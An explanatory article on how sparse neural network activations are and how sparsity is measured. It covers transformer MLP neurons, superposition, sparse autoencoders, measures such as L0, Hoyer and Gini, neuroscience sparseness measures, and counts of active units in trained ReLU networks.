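# How sparse or dense neural network activations are, and how sparsity is measured

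## What does it mean for activations to be sparse?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives. The activations of all the units in a layer, listed in a fixed order, form the layer's activation vector. Activations are sparse if only a small share of the units is active on any one input, and dense if most are. In a sparse layer, the active units usually change from one input to the next. Weight sparsity, where many of the network's connection strengths are zero whatever the input, is a different property, and a network can have either without the other.

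Whether a unit can be fully inactive depends on how it computes its output. A unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the result z. The simplest common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU unit is fully inactive when z is zero or negative. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) counts a unit as activated when its output is strictly positive. By that definition, a network with random weights starts with about half of its units active, because a random weighted sum is negative about as often as it is positive.

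Many later networks use smoother activation functions than the ReLU. In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) started from a random switch that multiplies z by one with probability Φ(z) and by zero otherwise, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The GELU is the average outcome, zΦ(z). The similar SiLU multiplies z by the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) instead. Both look like a ReLU with its corner rounded off, and both dip slightly below zero for negative inputs.

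| Weighted sum z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

A GELU or SiLU unit rarely outputs exactly zero, because z must be exactly zero or so negative that the computer rounds the output to zero. Counting zeros would therefore make such a network look completely dense, even if most of its activations were negligible. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the usual GELU in their image model with ReLU, which lowered accuracy on a large image-classification dataset only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58%. Measuring sparsity in a GELU or SiLU network without changing its activation function requires a threshold or some other measure than a count of zeros.

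### The layers of a transformer

Nearly all the measurements on language models concern the transformer, the architecture behind current systems. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that holds the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately, and researchers usually call the hidden units inside them the language model's neurons.

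With constants left out, an MLP layer with m hidden units computes

MLP(x) = σ(k₁·x) v₁ + σ(k₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(kₘ·x) vₘ

Here x is the residual stream vector, σ is the activation function, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the input and output weights of unit i. The dot product kᵢ·x is large when x points in a direction close to kᵢ. Applying σ to this dot product gives the unit's activation, and the layer adds vᵢ multiplied by that activation to the stream. A unit whose activation is zero adds nothing, so a computer could skip its part of the sum. In the base-sized models that Li and colleagues studied, x has 768 entries and the MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units, a typical ratio of one to four.

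Current language models mostly use a gated version of the layer, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed. Each hidden unit forms two weighted sums instead of one, passes the first through the activation function, and multiplies the result by the second. With SiLU as the activation function, the layer is called SwiGLU, which *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) calls the common choice in modern transformers. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models have no component that produces exact zeros. Gating also adds quantities to measure, since the two weighted sums and the product can each be more or less sparse. The product corresponds to the hidden activation in the formula above.

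### Why sparsity depends on the basis

The number of active entries in a vector depends on the basis, the set of axes along which the entries are measured. The vector (1, 0) has one active entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length and two active entries. The effect grows with the number of dimensions. Randomly rotating a 768-entry vector whose only nonzero entry is 1 spreads it over all 768 coordinates, with a typical size of about 0.04. A count of active entries is therefore informative only if there is some reason to prefer the chosen axes to others.

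For the hidden units of an MLP layer, the reason is the activation function. It acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its inputs is not equivalent to applying a linear map to its outputs. For example, a pair of ReLU units sends the inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) to (0, 0) and (1, 0). If we first rotate both inputs by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, −0.71) and (1.41, 0), which ReLU sends to (0.71, 0) and (1.41, 0). The second output is now twice the first, so any linear map that sends the first to (0, 0) also sends the second to (0, 0), and no linear map can recover the original pair of outputs.

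Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which linear transformations a later layer can undo. For ReLU, these are reorderings of the units, rescalings of each unit by a positive number, and combinations of the two. None of them changes how many entries are zero, so the number of active ReLU units doesn't depend on how someone chose to write the network down.

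Their experiments support this. In a small image classifier, they transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation. They also rotated the axes of a larger image model and counted how many of the resulting directions matched a recognisable visual concept. The share fell as the rotation grew, but only where an activation function followed. In two models without an activation function at that point, individual units were no easier to interpret than mixtures of units.

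A privileged basis is one that the architecture singles out. The residual stream has none built in, because layers read from it and write to it through full linear maps. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out the algebra. If we rotate the stream vector h to hQ and replace each weight matrix W that reads from it with QᵀW, the product is still (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, because a rotation matrix times its transpose is the identity. If we also rotate the outputs of the matrices that write to the stream, every later computation is unchanged. The normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer reads it can break this equivalence, but some versions of that step preserve it. With those versions, one could change the number of large coordinates in the stream almost at will without changing the model's outputs.

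In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream can be special even though the algebra doesn't make them so. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model whose stream has 1,280 coordinates, and found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. The extreme values disappeared after a random rotation, so they depended on the choice of axes. The experiments ruled out normalisation as the cause and made rounding error unlikely. The paper provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinates as special during training.

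The strength of the preference is unsettled. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that independently trained models have similar response patterns along individual stream coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of a 70-million-parameter model and found that their streams differed by rotations statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Both findings can be true if the preference is slight. In either case, the preference is a by-product of training, and a count of active stream coordinates does not mean the same thing as a count of active ReLU units.

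### Features and superposition

If the coordinates of a vector are arbitrary, researchers have to look for sparsity along other directions, and most look for directions that correspond to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or of Korean in a text. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

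They also assumed that networks represent features linearly. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and when features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the activation vector is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … . A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network could use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active as well. If features are sparse, two overlapping ones are rarely present together, and an activation function can filter out much of the remaining noise.

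Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at cos 72°, or about 0.31, along each of its neighbours.

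Sparse features need not produce sparse units. In the pentagon, which represents five features in two dimensions, a single active feature generally makes both coordinates of the vector nonzero. The representation is then sparse in features but completely dense in coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found this in small networks trained on synthetic data, and they considered it very unclear how far it would carry over to real networks.

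### Sparse autoencoders

To look for features in a real network, researchers need the directions, which nobody knows in advance. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns a set of candidates from recorded activations. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, slightly simplified, it has two steps:

Encoder: f = σ(Ex + b)

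Decoder: x̂ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E, adds a constant vector b, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The result f is the code, and each of its entries is a latent. The decoder computes x̂, an approximation of x, by summing the columns of a matrix D, each weighted by its latent, and adding a constant vector c. The columns of D form the dictionary. Training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct x accurately while leaving most latents at zero. Many papers call the latents "features", but a given latent may not correspond to a feature of the network.

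The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than x has dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on the 512 hidden units of a one-layer language model. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions, though their largest had 131,072. Overcompleteness gives the same vector many possible codes. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (0.71, 0.71) has the code (0.71, 0.71, 0), with two active latents, and also the code (0, 0, 1), with one. The second is preferable only because it is sparser. Finding the sparsest code is computationally intractable in general, and an autoencoder only approximates it. Bricken and colleagues saw some advantage in this, because a more powerful method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

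"Activations" can now refer to three things. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) use the term only for the outputs of the activation functions in MLP layers. Sun and colleagues use it for the residual stream, and others use it for the activations of an autoencoder's latents.

| Object | Length | What fixes the axes | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
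| MLP hidden units | Typically four times the residual stream | The layer's activation function | Common with ReLU, practically absent with GELU or SiLU |
| Residual stream | The width of the model | Nothing in the architecture | Practically absent |
| SAE code | Usually many times the vector it encodes | The autoencoder's own activation function | Nearly all entries, by design |

A finding about one of these objects does not carry over to the others. An autoencoder may describe a residual stream vector with a few dozen active latents even though every coordinate of that vector is nonzero. Because the autoencoder is trained to make its latents sparse, their sparsity alone is weak evidence about the underlying network. A low count of active ReLU units is better evidence because ordinary training includes no sparsity penalty, but it describes neurons, which may not correspond to features.

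### Why interpretability researchers care

Sparse activations can save computation. They also interest interpretability researchers, who try to explain how networks produce their outputs, because sparsity might make explanation manageable. Bricken and colleagues note that the volume of the space of possible activation vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can survey the whole space. But if each vector is a sum of a few parts from a fixed list, a researcher can study the parts one at a time and explain any particular vector by the few that are active in it.

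This works only if each part has a meaning of its own, and neurons often don't have one. For example, one neuron that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and superposition is one possible cause. Making neurons activate more sparsely does not necessarily prevent this. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

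They explained the result with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and exactly one of four equally likely features is present each time. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features.

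## How is sparsity measured, and do the measures agree?

The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries in a vector. A lower L0 means a sparser vector. Dividing L0 by the vector's length N gives the active fraction. If 92 of a layer's 3,072 ReLU units are above zero, its L0 is 92 and its active fraction is about 3%.

L0 ignores size, so an activation of 0.000001 counts as much as an activation of 100. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) examined fifteen measures from signal processing and judged L0 completely unsuitable for noisy data. The usual fix is to count only entries whose absolute value exceeds a threshold ε, but the result then depends on ε. For GELU outputs of −0.004 and −0.159, a threshold of 0.01 counts only the second as active, and a threshold of 0.2 counts neither. With a fixed threshold, the count also depends on the scale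 of the layer, since multiplying every activation by ten pushes more of them over the threshold.

### Measures of concentration

Other measures use no threshold and depend on how unevenly the total is spread across the entries. Below, c₁, …, c_N are the absolute values of the entries, L1 is their sum, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The ratio L1/L2 equals √k for a vector with k equal nonzero entries. It ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to √N, when all N entries are equal. Its square can therefore be read as an effective number of active entries. *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models* (Saphra and Lopez, 2019) applied the inverse ratio, L2/L1, to a small recurrent language model with 200 units per layer and found that frequent input words came to produce more concentrated activations than rare ones. L0 would be of little use in such a network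 because its units almost never output exactly zero.

The Hoyer measure rescales the ratio so that it runs from 0 (all entries equal) to 1 (a single nonzero entry):

Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the entries sorted from smallest to largest,

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ / L1) · (N − k + ½) / N

The Gini index is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by the smallest 10% of entries, the smallest 20%, and so on. If all entries are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal, and the Gini index is twice the area between the two. If k of the N entries are nonzero and equal, the index is 1 − k/N, which is the fraction of inactive entries.

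Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the values after subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting 3 gives the reduced kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* measures sparseness with reduced kurtosis, on the reasoning that a sparse response is mostly near its average and occasionally far from it.

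The top-p count is the smallest number of entries that together make up a share p of the L1 norm. Like L0, it is an integer, but it also depends on the magnitudes of the entries.

Two vectors with eight entries show how these measures differ. Both have three nonzero entries that add up to 10:

A = (8, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

B = (10/3, 10/3, 10/3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

A third vector, A′, is A with each zero replaced by 0.01.

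| Measure | A | B | A′ | Sparser means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Lower |
| Active fraction | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | Lower |
| L0 with a threshold of 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Lower |
| L1/L2 | 1.23 | 1.73 | 1.24 | Lower |
| Top-p count, p = 90% | 2 | 3 | 3 | Lower |
| Hoyer | 0.874 | 0.600 | 0.870 | Higher |
| Gini | 0.800 | 0.625 | 0.794 | Higher |
| Reduced kurtosis | 2.84 | −1.73 | 2.84 | Higher |

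L0 is 3 for both A and B, although a single entry holds 80% of the total in A. Replacing the zeros in A with 0.01 raises L0 from 3 to 8 but barely changes the Hoyer measure and the Gini index. The top-p count rises from 2 to 3 because the two largest entries hold exactly 90% of the total before the change and slightly less after it. Kurtosis is negative for B, which would make B less sparse than a normal distribution even though five of its eight entries are zero.

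In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) chose the Hoyer measure and the Gini index because both are insensitive to tiny entries. They studied small changes to an image that cause a classifier to make mistakes, and L0 would have counted changes too slight for anyone to see.

### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

To choose between measures on principle, Hurley and Rickard listed six changes to a vector and specified how each should affect its sparsity. Four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality, treating the size of an entry as wealth. The table gives the results for five of the fifteen measures. L0 here means the number of zeros, so a higher value means a sparser vector. Kurtosis is computed without subtracting the mean, as Σc⁴/(Σc²)².

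| Criterion and change | Required effect on sparsity | L0 | L2/L1 | Kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: move some of a larger entry to a smaller one | Falls | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling: multiply all entries by a positive constant | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide: add a positive constant to all entries | Falls | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
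| Cloning: join the vector to a copy of itself | None | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bill Gates: let one entry grow without limit | Rises | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babies: append a zero | Rises | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

This table differs in one cell from Hurley and Rickard's original, which lists L2/L1 as failing Rising Tide. That must be a mistake. Among vectors of the same length, the Hoyer measure rises exactly when L2/L1 rises, so either both pass or both fail, and Hoyer passes. For example, adding 0.5 to each entry of (1, 3, 5) lowers L2/L1 from 0.66 to 0.64, as Rising Tide requires.

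Kurtosis fails the Robin Hood criterion. Moving 0.01 from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest makes the vector more equal but raises its kurtosis from 0.656 to 0.659. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so the largest entry dominates. Shrinking the middle entry makes the largest stand out more, and this outweighs the effect of increasing the smallest.

The Gini index is the only one of the fifteen measures that meets all six criteria. Its formula divides by the L1 norm, so multiplying every entry by the same positive constant doesn't change the index, as Scaling requires. The weight (N − k + ½)/N is greater for smaller entries, so moving value from a large entry to a small one increases the weighted sum and lowers the index, as Robin Hood requires. Adding a positive constant to every entry makes their shares of the total more equal, which also lowers the index and satisfies Rising Tide.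 The index meets Cloning because the weight depends on an entry's relative rank, and duplicating every entry leaves the Lorenz curve unchanged.

The other two criteria follow from these. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning gives Babies. The proof for Babies starts with N + 1 copies of a vector with N entries, which together are as sparse as the original. Emptying one copy and distributing its contents over the others, in proportion to what they already hold, moves value from poorer entries to richer ones, so sparsity rises. The result is N enlarged copies and N zeros. After rescaling, this is N copies of the original vector with one zero appended to each, so appending a zero must make the vector sparser.

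The Hoyer measure fails only the Cloning criterion. It gives (1, 0) the maximum score of 1, because a single entry holds everything, but it gives the cloned vector (1, 0, 1, 0) a score of 0.59. The Gini index is 0.5 for both. Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is debatable for some applications, and that both measures meet every criterion that applies when the number of entries is fixed. The failure hardly matters in wide layers. For 92 equally active units out of 3,072, cloning lowers the Hoyer measure from 0.842 to 0.838.

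For the code of a sparse autoencoder, the Babies criterion (adding zeros increases sparsity) can cause more trouble than Cloning (duplicating the vector leaves sparsity unchanged). Adding 16,384 latents that never activate to a dictionary of 16,384 doesn't change how the code describes any input, but it halves the active fraction and raises both the Hoyer measure and the Gini index. L0, the count of nonzero entries, stays the same, which is a good reason to prefer it for comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The main objection to L0, that it counts near-zero values as nonzero, also matters less here because latents output exact zeros by design.

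### Where good measures disagree

Meeting the criteria doesn't settle every comparison. Consider two more vectors:

C = (8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

D = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The Hoyer measure is 0.57 for C and 0.45 for D, so by that measure C is sparser. The Gini index is 0.41 for C and 0.50 for D, which reverses the order. The measures can disagree here because the Lorenz curves of C and D cross. The largest entry makes up 53% of the total in C and 25% in D, but the smaller half of the entries makes up 27% in C and nothing in D. If one vector's Lorenz curve lies entirely below another's, every measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling ranks the two in the same order. When the curves cross, these criteria don't determine the order. The Hoyer measure gives more weight to the largest entry because it squares the entries, while the Gini index gives more weight to the many small ones.

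Trained networks can produce vectors like C. For example, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah examined a residual stream with extreme coordinates. Such a vector can count as sparse because of its peaks or dense because of its other coordinates, depending partly on the measure.

A single value is also hard to interpret without a reference point. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, attribute much of a long dispute about sparse coding in the brain to the lack of reference values. For long vectors, the values for some simple distributions are easy to calculate:

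| Entries | Active fraction | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero | 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| The same, after a ReLU | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 3% equal, the rest zero | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

A ReLU layer already has a Gini index of roughly 0.7 before any training. The same vector can have a Hoyer value of 0.83 and a Gini index of 0.97, so values from different measures can't be compared.

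Neural networks pose a further difficulty that the six criteria do not address, because the relative sizes of their activations are partly arbitrary. Godfrey and colleagues showed that the next layer can undo any rescaling of a ReLU unit by a positive number. For example, multiplying the first unit of B by ten gives (33.3, 3.3, 3.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). L0 is still 3, but the Hoyer measure rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the Gini index from 0.625 to 0.81. Gated layers allow the same rescaling, because the second weighted sum multiplies the result. A possible solution is to multiply each activation by the length of the unit's output weight vector before applying the measure. This product is the size of what the unit adds to the residual stream, and rescaling leaves it unchanged because the output weights change by the inverse factor.

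Even then, the formulas depend only on the sizes of the entries, not on whether later layers use them. Critical sparsity tests this directly. It is the largest share of activations that one can set to zero while a model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy.

### Why effective rank is a different property

Researchers sometimes list effective rank among the measures of sparsity, although it measures dimensionality. To apply it to activations, one records them for many inputs in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A standard decomposition of the matrix finds perpendicular directions and a number σₖ for each, called a singular value, that reflects how strongly the activations extend along it. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pₖ, and define

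effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

The exponent is the entropy of the shares. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. Otherwise it is smaller than the ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero singular value however small. Effective rank corrects this fault, as the Hoyer measure and the Gini index do for L0. In Roy and Vetterli's example, a four-by-four matrix with a correlation parameter ρ has an ordinary rank of 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. Its effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0 but only about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9. Del Giudice (2020) describes such measures as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

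A sparser set of activations can have higher dimensionality than a denser one. Suppose four inputs each activate a different one of four units, all at strength 1. Each activation vector has an L0 of 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero vector, but the effective rank of the set is 4, the maximum. If every input instead produces a nonzero multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), every vector is completely dense, but the effective rank is 1 because all the vectors lie on one line.

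Sparsity depends on the choice of axes. Roy and Vetterli prove that a rotation leaves effective rank unchanged, so effective rank can describe a residual stream without a choice of basis. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the stream is sparse in some particular basis.

Effective rank is understandably confused with measures of activation sparsity, because *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it outperforms other "sparse measures" for compressing networks. The goal there is weight matrices with few important singular values, so "sparse" describes the list of singular values. This has no bearing on how many units are active on an input.

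### Sparsity per input and rarity per unit

All the measures so far apply to a list of numbers. In a table of activations, that list can be a row, which holds the activations of all units on one input, or a column, which holds the activations of one unit on all inputs. Neuroscientists call sparsity along a row population sparseness and sparsity along a column lifetime sparseness. For a unit that is either on or off, lifetime sparseness depends only on its density, the share of inputs on which it is active.

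Here are three layers of four on/off units, with the activations of the four units listed in order:

| | Layer P | Layer Q | Layer R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| L0 on each input | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| Density of each unit | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1, ½, ¼, ¼ | ½, ½, ½, ½ |

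P and Q are equally sparse on every input, but Q has one unit that is always on and two that are rarely on. The units in P and R have the same densities, but R's units are either all on or all off for any given input. Sparsity on each input is therefore not enough to work out how often each unit is on, or vice versa.

The measure that neuroscientists commonly use for both goes back to a theory of memory. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, analysed networks that recover a whole stored pattern of firing from a part of it. Real neurons fire at graded rates, so the authors needed something more general than a share of active neurons. They used

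a = (mean rate)² / (mean of the squared rates)

If a share of the neurons fires at rate 1 and the others are silent, a equals that share, because the mean rate and the mean squared rate both equal it. For graded rates, a is (L1/L2)²/N, which is 0.19 for vector A and 0.375 for B. Among vectors with the same number of entries, a ranks sparsity in the same order as the Hoyer measure. In the theory, storage depended crucially on a. As a became small, the number of patterns the network could retrieve grew in proportion to 1/(a ln(1/a)).

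Treves and Rolls drew the firing rate of every neuron in every pattern independently from a single distribution. Averaging over neurons was then equivalent to averaging over patterns, so they did not need to separate the two kinds of sparseness. Experimental researchers did need to separate them, because for a long time they mostly recorded one neuron at a time. In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) showed monkeys 68 images, 23 of them faces, and measured how selectively single neurons in the temporal visual cortex responded. The average a was 0.65, which is far from sparse. When they first subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate, the average fell to 0.33. This drop illustrates the Rising Tide criterion, because a constant background makes any response look denser. Researchers face a similar choice about whether to subtract the offset when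 the outputs of artificial units have a constant one.

Later work often rescales the measure to (1 − a)/(1 − 1/N), which runs from 0 for a dense response to 1 for a sparse one. Both versions are called sparseness, so they are easy to confuse. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* applies the original measure, a, to the hidden units of an artificial network, so a low value means a selective unit. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies the rescaled version to model units, so selective units have high values.

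Berkes and colleagues point out that average lifetime and population sparseness are identical if the units are statistically independent. The responses of 29 neurons recorded in the temporal visual cortex of monkeys were close to independent, with an average correlation of only about 0.05 between two neurons. With the neurons scaled to the same average rate, lifetime and population a both averaged 0.77. The two averages differ when units tend to fire together, like those in layer R.

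Lifetime and population sparseness can disagree. Neuroscientists who compared several schemes for encoding natural images found no correlation between the lifetime kurtosis of the units and population sparseness. Codes with filters resembling the edge detectors of the visual cortex had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Three measures of population sparseness, however, agreed closely. In that comparison, the choice between lifetime and population sparseness mattered more than the choice of formula.

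Berkes and colleagues measured lifetime and population sparseness in the visual cortex of ferrets between the opening of their eyes and adulthood. They used the rescaled Treves-Rolls measure for both, and also measured the share of neurons with activity below a threshold. All three measures fell with age, whereas a standard sparse coding model, which learns to represent images with few active units, became sparser by all three as it learned. They concluded that the visual cortex does not actively maximise sparseness. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* uses the same three measures and disputes the inference, because models of this type can also become less sparse while they learn. So even when the measures agree, a fall in sparseness during learning doesn't rule out sparseness as the goal.

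Measuring population sparseness directly requires recording many neurons at once. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* did this in awake monkeys and found that about 0.5% of the neurons responded to a given natural image at or above half the maximal level, which was considerably sparser than earlier estimates from single neurons had suggested. In artificial networks, researchers can record every unit on every input, so they don't need to infer one kind of sparsity from the other.

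### Mean L0 and the densities of units

There is one exact link between rows and columns. Let sᵢₜ be 1 if unit i is active on input t and 0 otherwise, and let T be the number of inputs. The L0 on input t is the sum of sᵢₜ over all units, and the density ρᵢ of unit i is the average of sᵢₜ over all inputs. Changing the order of the sums gives

mean L0 = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ sᵢₜ = Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ sᵢₜ = Σᵢ ρᵢ

The average number of active units per input equals the sum of all the units' densities. This holds even if the units are not independent, because both quantities equal the number of active cells in the table divided by the number of inputs. In each of the three layers above, the mean L0 is 2 and the four densities add up to 2.

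Dividing by the number of units gives the mean density. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 82 has a mean density of 82/16,384, or 0.5%. But this average is compatible with very different dictionaries:

| Densities of the 16,384 latents | Mean L0 |
|---|---|
| All latents active on 0.5% of tokens | 82 |
| 100 latents active on 41% of tokens, the others on 0.25% | 82 |
| 82 latents active on every token, the others never | 82 |

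In the last case the autoencoder uses the same 82 directions for every token, so the code is no longer sparse in any useful sense, although its L0 is unchanged. The latents' densities must add up to 82, so at most 820 latents can be active on more than 10% of tokens. Within that limit, the mean doesn't show how the densities are spread, so researchers also plot histograms of them.

Density can vary widely between real neurons. In recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, a model with the same density for every neuron fitted extremely poorly, while a model with two groups of neurons fitted very well. In the two-group model, 7% of the cells each responded to 2.6% of the stimuli, and the other 93% each responded to only 0.1%. The mean density over all the cells is then about 0.28%, nearly three times the density of a typical cell, and the small group accounts for about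 two thirds of all responses.

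## How many units are active in trained ReLU networks?

In a ReLU network, inactive units output exactly zero, so researchers can count the active ones without choosing a threshold. They have made such counts since the first deep ReLU networks, and the results range from a few per cent of units to more than half.

### Early image and text classifiers

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio trained classifiers with two or three hidden layers on four sets of small images. On average, 83.4% of hidden activations were zero for handwritten digits, 73.8% for toys on cluttered backgrounds, 72.0% for colour photographs and 68.0% for distorted characters. So between 17% and 32% of the units were active, compared with about 50% before training. They contrast these levels with an estimate that only 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at once.

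These levels are partly a design choice, because the training objective included a penalty on the L1 norm of the activations. Glorot and colleagues trained 200 networks on the digits with penalties of different strengths to test how sparsity affected accuracy. Networks with 70% to almost 85% zeros had similar error rates, and accuracy fell only above that range.

The same paper shows that sparse inputs need not lead to sparse hidden layers. In one task, networks predicted a restaurant's star rating from which of 5,000 common words appeared in a review. Only 0.6% of the input entries were nonzero, but in a network with one hidden layer, only 28.9% of the hidden activations were zero, fewer than one would expect with random weights. With three hidden layers, the share was 53.9%. Both networks were trained with an L1 penalty.

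### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. VGG-16 is a network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) ran 50,000 photographs through it and recorded how often the outputs of each channel or unit were zero. The layer averages ranged from 31% zeros in the second layer to 93% in the last convolutional layer, and were about 75% in the two fully connected hidden layers.

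Hu and colleagues found that 631 neurons in the network were zero more than 90% of the time. They treat a whole channel as one neuron and calculate a channel's percentage of zeros across all positions in all images. A channel that responds at 5 of every 100 positions would therefore count as 95% zero, even if it responded somewhere in every image.

The researchers suspected that the neurons that output zero most often were redundant, so they removed them from two layers, retrained the network and repeated the process six times. One layer shrank from 512 channels to 390 and the other from 4,096 units to 1,513, while accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.4%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, but clearly not all of the original units were necessary. In a smaller network, trimming one layer from 500 units to 349 lowered its share of zeros from 52% to 43% without reducing accuracy. The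 active fraction depends partly on how many spare units a layer has.

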